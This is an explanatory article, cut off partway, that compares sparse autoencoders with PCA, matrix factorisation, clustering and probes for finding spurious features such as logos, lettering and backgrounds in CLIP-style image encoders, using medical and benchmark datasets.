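# Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler baselines for finding spurious image features

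## Spurious image features and the methods used to look for them

A spurious feature is a property of images that correlates with a label in the data but is not part of the label's meaning. Most photographs of water birds show water, so a classifier can score well on them by responding to the water, but then misclassify a duck in a field. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in 1900s Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists backgrounds, textures and watermarks among the shortcuts in ordinary photographs, and hospital identifiers and scanner properties among those in medical images.

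If someone already suspects that an image model relies on water in the background, they can label some images for water and check. Finding a spurious feature that nobody has thought of is harder. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are networks that represent a model's internal activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and their advocates propose using them to find such features without labelling them first. Older methods that need less compute could do the same job, and it is not obvious that SAEs do it better.

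### An X-ray encoder and the writing on the films

An image encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other systems to use. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied what makes such encoders treat two images as alike. Their medical example was PubMedCLIP, a version of OpenAI's CLIP. They describe its training data as a very large collection of X-ray scans. But Eslami, de Melo and Meinel (2021), who built the model, describe the data in *Does CLIP Benefit Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* as about 80,000 captioned radiology images from PubMed articles, including ultrasound, MRI and mammography as well as X-rays.

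Kauffmann and colleagues pooled two collections of chest X-rays to imitate the first months of the pandemic, when COVID images were scarce. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images, all from before COVID existed. A public GitHub repository supplied another 535, of which 342 showed COVID and 193 did not. They trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's embeddings to tell COVID from non-COVID images. Its class-balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) was 88.6% on 140 test images.

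The overall score masks a large difference between sources. The classifier got every NIH image right but only 75.2% of the GitHub images, and it flagged 40% of the COVID-negative GitHub images as COVID. The test set had only 25 of those negatives, so the 40% is ten images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. An error rate anywhere in that range would make the classifier useless in a clinic, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

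To trace the errors to the encoder, the group used BiLRP, a technique for explaining similarity scores. The similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is the dot product of their embeddings, $\langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle$. BiLRP works back through the network layer by layer and divides this score among pairs of patches, one from each image. For pairs of COVID-positive scans, the largest shares went to text annotations that appeared on both scans. The two embeddings were close, as they should be for two COVID patients, but because of the annotations. A similar analysis of the finished classifier showed that it treated annotations in the upper right corner as evidence against COVID. The negatives from GitHub had different annotations from the NIH negatives, so the classifier often labeled them positive.

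PubMedCLIP may contribute less to this than the paper suggests. Of the 2,720 negative training images, 2,552 came from the NIH, while every positive came from GitHub. Researchers had warned of this set-up in COVID models, calling it "worst-case confounding" (reported by the University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). If the positives come from one dataset and the negatives from another, a model can learn to tell the datasets apart without learning the disease. Kauffmann and colleagues deliberately came close to that arrangement, and they tried no second encoder on the X-rays. The BiLRP maps are better evidence about the encoder because they do not depend on the classifier, but the paper shows them only as examples and gives no count.

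For ordinary photographs, the group did make the missing comparison. It tested CLIP against SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn from images alone, and against a conventional supervised network, on eight classes of truck from ImageNet. CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks depended on a printed logo in the lower left corner, while for SimCLR and Barlow Twins it depended on the truck. The group then pasted a similar logo into all 400 test images. The accuracy of the classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, while the other three lost less than a percentage point each. With the logo added, 55.1% of the CLIP classifier's errors were images mislabeled as garbage trucks, compared with under 15% for the others. This is good evidence because only the logo changed in the images and the other classifiers' accuracy barely moved. The harm was modest, though, since even with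 the logo the CLIP classifier was about as accurate as the one built on Barlow Twins (80.2%).

A third experiment, on sixteen classes of fish, gives weaker evidence. The maps for all three encoders centred on the people holding the fish. On images with people, rebalanced so that the presence of a person no longer helped predict the class, SimCLR fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins from 83.1% to 75.6%. But SimCLR did just as badly on images without people (78.4%), so only Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% on those images, shows a loss that can be attributed to the people.

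All these figures are from the 2024 preprint. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work.

### How a flaw in an encoder reaches other systems

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that share an embedding space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP and describes its training. Given a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions, the model must pick the true pairs out of the $N \times N$ possible ones. Training raises the cosine similarity of true pairs (the dot product after scaling both embeddings to length one) and lowers it for false pairs. Each batch held 32,768 pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute CLIP's sensitivity to lettering to this objective, because words in a picture are a good clue to its caption.

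A shared space allows zero-shot classification, that is, classification with no training examples for the task. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", embeds the sentences, and assigns each image to the class whose sentence lies closest:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \ \cos\big(\Phi(x),\, t_c\big)$$

where $t_c$ is the text embedding for class $c$. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without any of the 1.28 million labelled images that a supervised model would use.

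Many users instead train a small classifier on top of the encoder, as in the X-ray case. The scores of a linear support vector machine, the type Kauffmann and colleagues used, can take either of two forms:

$$f(x) = w^\top \Phi(x) + \theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x_i) \rangle + \theta$$

On the right-hand side, the classifier's output for a new image is a weighted sum of that image's similarities to the training images $x_i$. A flaw in how the encoder measures similarity can therefore affect every classifier built on it. For example, if lettering makes images similar, all of those classifiers can use lettering, whatever their purpose.

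A classifier may not use every feature the encoder provides, though. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend on the later training data, and if logos appear on every kind of truck in that data, the logo does little to help classify them. But a later classifier cannot make up for an encoder that barely represents a useful feature. The concern about the fish was that the embedding represents the fish itself only faintly, so a classifier could come to rely on even a mild correlation between people and certain species.

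### The methods

Four of the methods are close relatives. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, write them as one problem with different constraints. Stack the embeddings of $n$ images (or image patches) as the rows of a matrix $A$, and look for a dictionary $D$ of directions and a matrix of codes $Z$ that together rebuild it:

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The norm is the sum of squared errors. Each column of $D$ is a direction in embedding space, and each row of $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in one image.

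In **k-means clustering**, each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Each image therefore belongs to only one cluster, so an image of a duck on a pond can be grouped with ducks or with ponds, but not both. The directions are the cluster averages.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** requires the directions to be orthogonal, $D^\top D = I$, and orders them by the variance they carry. An image usually has a positive or negative amount of every component. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) points out that components partly cancel one another when they add up to an image, so a single component can be hard to interpret. One remedy is varimax rotation, which rotates the leading components so that each image scores high on few of them.

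**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** requires $Z \ge 0$ and $D \ge 0$, so it can only add parts. The plain version needs data without negative entries. CLIP's final embeddings have many negative entries, and for such data Fel and colleagues use variants that relax the non-negativity constraint. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) places NMF's sparsity between that of k-means, which has a single active entry, and that of PCA, in which nearly all entries are active.

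**A sparse autoencoder** computes the code with a small network. In the standard form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder maps the embedding $x$ to a code $z$ and a decoder maps it back:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

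$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss punishes poor reconstruction, and the second punishes large codes, which pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. Each entry is a latent, with a direction (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and a strength for each input. The penalty has a side effect: it shrinks the latents that ought to be active as well. The TopK variant, which goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), avoids this by keeping the $k$ largest entries, zeroing the rest and dropping the penalty:

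$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

An SAE's dictionary can be far larger than the embedding, whereas PCA on 768-number vectors yields at most 768 directions. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on vectors of that size from inside CLIP. With the penalty version, they counted 300 to 700 active latents per image patch, far more than the 20 to 50 per token in comparable SAEs on the language model GPT-2.

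Two further methods start from a feature that someone has already named. **A linear probe** is a linear classifier, $p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts the score to a probability. The user trains it on embeddings labelled for the feature, such as water or no water. **A text-prompt direction** needs the feature's name but no labelled images. The user embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a lake" with CLIP's text encoder and scores each image by its cosine similarity to that embedding, or uses the difference between the embeddings of two phrases ("on water" minus "on land") as the direction. This is the same technique as zero-shot classification, and it works only where images and text share an embedding space.

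Papers usually measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average embedding, and sparsity by $L_0$, the number of active entries per input. Neither is strong evidence that the directions are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent could reconstruct its input perfectly and still be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They therefore also fit a probe to one latent at a time and keep the best result, which tests whether any single latent tracks a known property. A related measure is AUROC, the probability that a random image with the property scores higher than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing).

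### Datasets with known spurious features

To compare methods one needs images in which the spurious feature is already known. Four sources are common.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Origin of the link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land in the background | The makers pasted birds onto chosen backgrounds |
| CelebA | Usually blond hair or not | Gender | The mix of celebrities in the collection |
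| NICO++ | Kind of animal or object | Setting, such as grass, water, rock or dim light | Experimenters choose which classes to show in which settings |
| ISIC | Benign or malignant skin lesion | Coloured patches, rulers or ink marks beside the lesion | Habits of the clinics that took the pictures |

In the usual version of Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds of each kind appear on the matching background, which makes it a clean but rather artificial test. By contrast, the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has coloured patches that nobody added deliberately and that appear almost only beside benign lesions. It may also contain artefacts that nobody has identified. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) used both experimentally controlled artefacts and artefacts already in the data, across four medical datasets.

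Many papers that use CelebA predict hair colour and treat gender as the spurious feature. Joseph and colleagues instead predict gender and treat blond hair as the spurious feature, so CelebA scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

Average accuracy hides the damage on all of these, because most images follow the rule. The standard measure is worst-group accuracy. It splits the test images into groups by label $y$ and spurious feature $a$, and reports the lowest accuracy:

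$$\min_{y,\,a}\ P\big(\hat{y} = y \mid Y = y,\ A = a\big)$$

Joseph and colleagues measured unmodified CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds at 68.81% overall and 22.43% in the worst group, well below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

### Discovering, detecting and removing

In papers on spurious features, "finding" one can mean discovering a feature that nobody had named, detecting one that was already named, or removing one. Each claim needs different evidence, and success at one task is weak support for success at another.

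To count as discovery, a method must show a person the spurious feature without using labels for that feature. (Some methods called "label-free" still use class labels.) A fair test would report how many candidates people had to inspect, how high the spurious feature ranked, and whether someone who did not know the answer could recognise it. A separate check is then needed to confirm that the model relies on the feature. The BiLRP study has a reasonable claim to discovery. Its maps needed no record of which hospital an X-ray came from, a person noticed the lettering, and in the truck case an intervention confirmed that the model relied on the feature. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tries to remove the need for a person. It builds a graph of the concepts inside a vision transformer and the relations between them, and flags concepts that the model relies on for a class but that rarely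 accompany the class "in the unbiased environment". Someone or something still has to specify what the unbiased environment looks like. The examples it shows concern two ImageNet classes, freight cars and hummingbirds.

Some features can't be identified by eye. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) showed that encoders pick up traces of JPEG compression and camera settings. These traces can correlate with content. In a large web collection, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Even if a method isolated such a trace perfectly, a person looking at its top-scoring images would see nothing in common.

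Detection is easier than discovery because someone has already named the feature and labelled examples of it. It is evaluated by accuracy or AUROC on held-out images. A method that uses an SAE can still be detection. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of false alarms about construction-site hazards, trained TopK SAEs without labels, but it found the relevant latents by ranking them by AUROC against labels for workers, excavators and the relation between them.

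A feature that is easy to detect may also have no effect on a model's predictions, and Stojnić and colleagues measure the two separately. They measure detectability by how well a linear probe predicts the compression setting or camera from an image's embedding. To measure interference, they classify each image by its nearest neighbours and calculate the difference in accuracy between when images of the right class share its compression setting and when images of the wrong classes do. They also trained encoders on three web subsets with stronger, natural and weaker links between camera settings and content. Interference was highest with the stronger links and tended to be lowest with the weaker ones. The probe results were less conclusive, so an auditor using only the probe could have missed this pattern.

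Removal takes an intervention. One has to delete the feature, show that the worst group improves, show that the rest of the model's performance survives, and show that deleting something else would not have done as well. Joseph and colleagues did most of this. They split the training images by the spurious feature, blond or not, and picked every latent whose average activation was higher by some threshold $\tau$ on the blond side:

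$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{\text{blond}}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{not blond}}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\}$$

Setting those latents to zero raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 77.78% to 81.11% at the best layers. The same method raised it on Waterbirds from 22.43% to 24.61%, but made no difference to it at seven of the twelve layers. Zeroing CLIP's own neurons by the same rule gave at most about one point on CelebA and nothing on Waterbirds, so the SAE did improve on the neurons. But these results use the best SAE for each layer and task, which inflates a two-point gain. The procedure also began with labels for the feature it removed, so the results are no evidence that anyone would have found blond hair by browsing 49,152 latents.

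Removing a spurious feature does not require an SAE either. Kauffmann and colleagues deleted five feature maps (output channels) from an early layer of CLIP, choosing those that responded most to text. Accuracy on the trucks with the pasted logo rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on the original images. When they deleted twenty maps, accuracy fell to 81.2% on both sets of images.

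## The case that sparse autoencoders find features simpler methods miss

The main claim for SAEs is that they can find features nobody has named, whereas the experiments on blond hair and pasted logos removed features that someone had already named. The claim rests on the theory that an encoder may store more features than its embedding has dimensions, while any one image shows only a few of them. If this is right, a large dictionary with few active entries suits the data better than using orthogonal axes or assigning each image to a single cluster.

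### More features than dimensions

Interpretability researchers call this kind of storage superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks trained on synthetic data. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones on orthogonal axes, much as PCA would, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

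Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart, so a feature with strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The ReLU can filter out small false readings, but this also weakens the true ones. If several features are active at once, their false readings add up and become hard to tell from real ones. Superposition therefore works only when features are rare enough that several are seldom active at once.

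A space with $n$ dimensions has only $n$ exactly orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal ones grows exponentially with $n$. Results from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, show that one can often recover a long vector from a few measurements if most of its entries are zero. An embedding of 768 numbers could therefore store thousands of recoverable features, far more than the 768 directions PCA can find.

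Researchers applied sparse codes to images before CLIP existed. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) proposed that cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular places and angles because the brain codes natural scenes sparsely. It also examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions.

Image encoders may not store features this way, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence that they do. It scored SAE latents and raw neurons in CLIP by how similar their activating images are. A separate encoder measures the similarity of each pair of images, and the score is an average that gives more weight to pairs in which both images activate the latent or neuron strongly. The best raw neuron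 scored 0.01 in every layer tested. The best SAE latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE, and even SAEs no wider than the layer easily beat the neurons. In a study with 71 people and 1,000 questions, participants' choice of the more uniform set of images agreed with the score 79% of the time.

These scores are for the best latent, though, and a wide SAE has many chances to produce one good latent. The measure also puts raw neurons at a disadvantage. They tend to be active to some degree on nearly every image, so their score averages over nearly every pair. Principal components would have the same disadvantage. The result is good evidence that people can interpret some sparse latents more easily than neurons, but weaker evidence that the latents contain features PCA would miss.

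### A worked example with two artefacts

Suppose 1% of skin photographs contain a ruler and, independently, 1% contain an ink mark. The encoder represents them along orthogonal directions $r$ and $m$, each with strength 1 when present. The variance along either direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0099$.

PCA chooses directions by variance, and here every direction in the plane of $r$ and $m$ has the same variance. It may therefore return the mixtures

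$$c_1 = \frac{r + m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad c_2 = \frac{r - m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A ruler image scores 0.71 on both $c_1$ and $c_2$, while an ink image scores 0.71 on $c_1$ and −0.71 on $c_2$. The images that score highest on $c_1$ would therefore be a mix of rulers and ink marks. If no image contained both artefacts, PCA would have to return these mixtures, because the variances along $c_2$ and $c_1$ would differ (0.0100 and 0.0098).

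Both pairs of directions reconstruct the images perfectly, so reconstruction error can't decide between them, but a sparsity penalty can. The penalty adds up the sizes of the active entries. With separate directions, the code for a ruler image costs 1. With the mixtures it costs 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. In 10,000 images one would expect 99 with only a ruler, 99 with only ink and one with both, for a total cost of 200 with separate directions and 281 with mixtures. (Since latents can't be negative, an SAE would also need a third latent to use the mixtures at all.)

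Clustering has a different problem. It puts the ruler images in their own cluster only if the ruler affects the embedding more than the lesion does. Otherwise, it scatters them among clusters of similar lesions.

The example favours SAEs by giving the two artefacts equal variances. If rulers appeared in 2% of the images, the variances would be 0.0196 and 0.0099, and PCA would separate the artefacts correctly. Varimax rotation would also help when the variances are equal. PCA's more basic limitation is that its directions must be orthogonal. If the encoder represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap and no set of principal components can match them all.

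The same arithmetic works against SAEs when two features usually appear together. For an image with both a ruler and an ink mark, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate latents but only 1.41 with a single latent along $c_1$. This matters because spurious features, by definition, tend to appear with something else. On Waterbirds, for example, an SAE with spare latents could lower its loss by using one for "water bird on water". An auditor would see water birds on water whether they looked at that latent or at one for water birds alone.

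### Rare features compete for latents

A large dictionary doesn't guarantee a latent for every feature. Suppose an artefact has strength $a$, the SAE has an L1 penalty $\lambda$, and all dictionary directions have length one. If the artefact has a dedicated latent with activation $z$, each artefact image costs

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, where the cost is $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. Without the latent, the SAE misses the artefact completely and the cost is $a^2$. When $a > \lambda/2$, the latent therefore saves

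$$a^2 - \lambda a + \frac{\lambda^2}{4} = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

per artefact image. Averaged over all images, the saving is $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$, where $p$ is the fraction of images with the artefact. Take $\lambda = 0.2$. An artefact of strength 1 saves 0.81 per image that contains it, and one of strength 0.5 saves 0.16, so the weaker artefact must be about five times as common to have an equal claim on a latent. An artefact of strength 0.1 or less gets no latent however common it is.

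PCA has a similar bias, since the variance of a rare artefact is roughly $pa^2$. The SAE's advantage is that it can have many more latents than PCA has components, and a larger dictionary has room for rarer features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) modelled how a whole dictionary is divided among features. In their simplest model, each feature is either present with strength 1 or absent. When present, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent and $\lambda$ if it has one. The best use of $N$ latents is then to give one to each of the $N$ most common features. They note that this agrees with earlier work on language models, where SAEs learned concepts roughly in order of frequency.

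SAEs can miss more features when a common feature varies continuously. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle and found that adding latents, up to dozens, kept lowering the loss as each latent covered a shorter arc. Latents used this way are not available for rare features. In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this and all others were simply present or absent, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features. In photographs, the colour of the light or the angle of the camera might have the same effect.

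Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in practice. Whether it does depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off and how slowly the loss on the continuous feature falls, and nobody knows either for real networks. When their toy features varied in strength as well as in angle, the loss levelled off early and few latents were wasted. Still, an auditor who finds no latent for an artefact can't conclude that the encoder doesn't use it.

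### Known and unknown concepts

SAEs have done badly in several large tests on language models. The most direct defence of them comes from Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that the tests measured the wrong thing, because tasks such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, steering a model towards a topic, or making it forget dangerous knowledge all start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. They see more promise for SAEs in tasks where the goal is to discover the concept.

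They call a concept "unknown" when the researcher can't say in advance that it answers the question. The concept itself may be familiar, like the water behind a water bird.

Peng and colleagues also explain why simpler methods win on known concepts. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original embedding, which puts a classifier that uses it at a disadvantage. Prompting steers language models well because their developers trained them to follow instructions. But neither a probe nor a prompt can produce a list of candidate features that nobody has thought of. Peng and colleagues don't rule out SAEs for known concepts, and they cite some recent work with better results.

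They describe two successes at discovery. In the first, researchers trained an SAE on embeddings of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted reader engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than selecting features directly from the embeddings, prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases. Human raters also found the hypotheses more helpful. In the second, researchers studied how a language model wrote a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in that word. Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

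Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable latents are less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A "ruler" latent may miss many rulers, but a researcher who gets the idea of rulers from it can label the data for rulers directly, test the hypothesis on those labels and discard the latent.

This is a good answer for false alarms but not for misses. If the SAE has no latent for an artefact, there is nothing to label or test. The information loss that makes SAEs worse at detection can also hide a feature from someone trying to discover it. Both successes also come from text. Peng and colleagues propose that SAEs could help with spurious correlations, but they report no result. The alternatives they mention for the headlines don't include PCA on the same embeddings, so even that comparison omits the baseline that matters most here.

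### Unexpected features in CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, come closer to a real test of discovery in an image encoder. They trained TopK SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from the last transformer block of several CLIP models. Each SAE had 30,000 latents, of which 64 could be active per image.

They then named each latent using a second, smaller CLIP model. This model embedded the images that activated the latent most strongly, and the latent received the ImageNet-21k class name closest to the average embedding. A low similarity even to the closest name suggested that the latent responded to something outside ImageNet-21k's many thousands of classes.

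In the SAE for the model ViT-L/14, 17,455 latents were active on at least 20 images. They received 5,363 distinct names, while PCA's directions received fewer than 500. The raw neurons also covered a much narrower range than the SAE. Dreyer and colleagues compared the three methods only on this point, and the result is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems. PCA on this model's embeddings gives at most 1,024 directions, so it could not have produced 5,363 names. The SAE produced about one distinct name for every three latents, and PCA may have done as well per direction. The procedure also gives every direction a name, however poor the match. By the group's own measure of visual similarity, the top images for most latents were unexpectedly incoherent, although strongly activating latents tended to be clearer (a correlation of 0.75).

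*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, cites a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A count of distinct names would therefore need a similar control with random directions.

The next step was to measure whether CLIP's output depends on a latent. The output $y$ is the cosine similarity between an image $x$ and a text $t$, and the relevance of latent $j$ is the change in $y$ when its activation $a_j$ goes to zero. Dreyer and colleagues approximated this with a gradient, which avoids running the model again for each latent:

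$$R_j(x, t) = y(x,t) - y(x,t)\big|_{a_j = 0} \approx a_j\, \frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

They checked the approximation on 100 ImageNet classes, with 50 images each, by deleting latents in order of relevance. The output fell faster than with most other orderings they tried. But the ordering became much less accurate when they averaged relevance over random images instead of images of the class. The method needs no labels for spurious features, but it works best with class labels.

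Once latents have names and relevance scores, one way to find surprises is to look for highly relevant latents that match no expected name. For the examples they show, Dreyer and colleagues used strong activation as a stand-in for relevance and found latents for clip art, video-game renderings, watermarks, image captions, car logos and maps of US states. An auditor would want to know about several of these, though strong activation alone doesn't show that any prediction depends on them.

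The second is to look for latents that matter more than they should. For each class, Dreyer and colleagues recorded the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of a latent's relevance on true images of the class. They then took images from other classes that CLIP nevertheless matched strongly to the class name, and flagged latents with

$$\frac{R_j(x,t) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j} > 3$$

They inspected the flagged latents by hand and kept 232 failure cases.

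| Kind of failure | Cases | Example or description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word with two meanings | 76 | "Crane" as a bird or a machine |
| Compound noun | 78 | "Egyptian cat" |
| Lettering in the image | 21 | Printed text that misleads CLIP |
| Spurious visual correlation | 57 | An object or setting that often accompanies the class |

Two thirds of these are problems with the text prompt, not the image. The other 78 are the kind of problem that label-free discovery is supposed to find, and finding them without naming them first is an achievement. It is unclear how much work this took, because Dreyer and colleagues don't report how many flagged latents turned out to be harmless. The 57 spurious correlations could be most of what a person had to look at or a small part of it. They also don't report how many of the 50 ImageNet artefacts known from earlier work the search would have recovered,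 although they added those artefacts to their test images.

For their medical case, the group trained a linear classifier to separate melanoma from other lesions, using embeddings from WhyLesion-CLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The data were 3,629 melanoma images and 4,000 others from ISIC 2019. Two of the most influential latents, which contributed 4.9% and 2.8% of the classifier's output on average, responded to a red or pink hue that the group regarded as a background artefact. When the group made the test images redder, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9% and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%, because the classifier associated red with lesions other than melanoma.

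The group then used one of the latents to reduce the problem. It calculated the difference between the average embedding of images that activated the latent strongly and the average embedding of those that activated it weakly. It then added random amounts of this difference to the embeddings while training a new classifier. Extra red lowered the new classifier's performance on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before.

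This is the best evidence in the paper, because the group changed the images themselves and the errors moved in the direction expected from the latents. But doubling the red channel is a drastic change, and the group reported no comparison with green or blue. It is also unclear whether the feature was entirely spurious. In the new classifier, the latent used for the repair counted as evidence for melanoma, and Dreyer and colleagues consider redness valid evidence if it is in the lesion itself.

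The case is also little evidence about superposition. That latent had a mean activation of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 0.65, so it must have been active on most images. In theory, PCA will miss rare, tightly packed features, but this was a common colour cast, and a principal component might well have picked it up. Dreyer and colleagues could have checked, because their relevance formula works for any set of directions that add up to the embedding, including principal components. However, they used only an SAE in both the search for failures and the melanoma study. Direct comparisons have to come from elsewhere, such as rediscovery scores that compare latents with PCA and k-means, or trials of ConceptScope, an SAE-based tool, on datasets with known biases.

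## The case that PCA, matrix factorisation and clustering are enough

Several groups have used PCA and similar methods to build tools for spurious features, and some of their gains are much larger than the two to three points that Joseph and colleagues got by zeroing SAE latents. These results show that the older methods may work well enough to make an SAE unnecessary, but they can't show that those methods beat SAEs, because none of the groups ran an SAE for comparison.

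### Rotated PCA

PCA could not separate the ruler from the ink mark because they had equal variance, which left the choice of directions open. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, add a second criterion for choosing directions. They first test whether CLIP's embeddings have any preferred directions.

Zhao and colleagues start with singular value decomposition (SVD), which is equivalent to PCA if the data are centred first. It factors the matrix of embeddings as $A = UDV^\top$. Each row of $U$ describes one image, the columns of $V$ are orthogonal directions, and $D$ holds the size of each direction. If the embeddings had no structure beyond their variances, the rows of $U$ would be spread evenly in every direction. They therefore make copies of $U$ and rotate each row independently at random, which preserves its length but destroys any tendency of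 the images to line up along shared directions. They then compare the real rows with the copies on kurtosis, which measures how often extreme values occur, and on the best achievable value of the Varimax criterion described below.

Both statistics lay well outside the range of the scrambled copies for ImageNet photographs, but not for images of pure noise (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81). A plot of two rotated components shows the ImageNet images as streaks radiating from the centre. Sparse features would produce this pattern, because most images lack a given feature and the rest have varying amounts of it. The test therefore supports the premise behind SAEs as much as the case for Varimax. It also tests the whole cloud, so passing it doesn't mean that any particular direction is meaningful.

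Varimax keeps the leading $k$ directions and looks for the rotation $R$ that maximises

$$v(R) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i\ell}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right], \qquad Z = UDR$$

where $z_{i\ell}$ is the amount of direction $\ell$ in image $i$. The bracket is the variance of the squared amounts, which is large when a few images have a lot of the direction and most have almost none. Varimax also separates the ruler from the ink mark, because the fourth powers for an image with one artefact add up to 1 along the separate directions and only 0.5 along the mixtures. The rotation needs no training and costs nothing in reconstruction, since the rotated directions span the same space as the original ones.

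Zhao and colleagues prove that Varimax recovers the true directions if the features occur independently of one another and their strengths have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Rare artefacts meet the second condition, because a feature that is either present or absent meets it if it appears in fewer than about 21% of images. But the first condition is a problem, because a spurious feature is by definition not independent of the class. In the ruler and ink example, Varimax switches to the mixtures once more than 20% of the images with either artefact contain both. An L1 penalty choosing between the same two pairs of directions would not switch until about 41% of those images contain both. The problem may be less severe in real embeddings. Of the six Waterbirds concepts that the paper shows, some are about the habitat and others about the bird.

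The group tested removing spurious concepts by splitting the embeddings of a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32, 512 dimensions) into 50 concepts, setting the spurious ones to zero, rebuilding the embeddings and classifying them zero-shot.

| Embedding | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 84.8% | 38.1% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
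| Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | 85.5% | 39.0% | 78.1% | 74.9% |
| Rebuilt without the spurious concepts | 89.6% | 60.7% | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The 22.6% increase in worst-group accuracy that the paper reports on Waterbirds is actually an increase of 22.6 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour and the spurious feature was eyeglasses, the gain was 0.9 points, and 0.7 of that came from rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything. On iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs with 182 classes, removing concepts tied to the camera's location raised accuracy from 6.2% to 18.8%.

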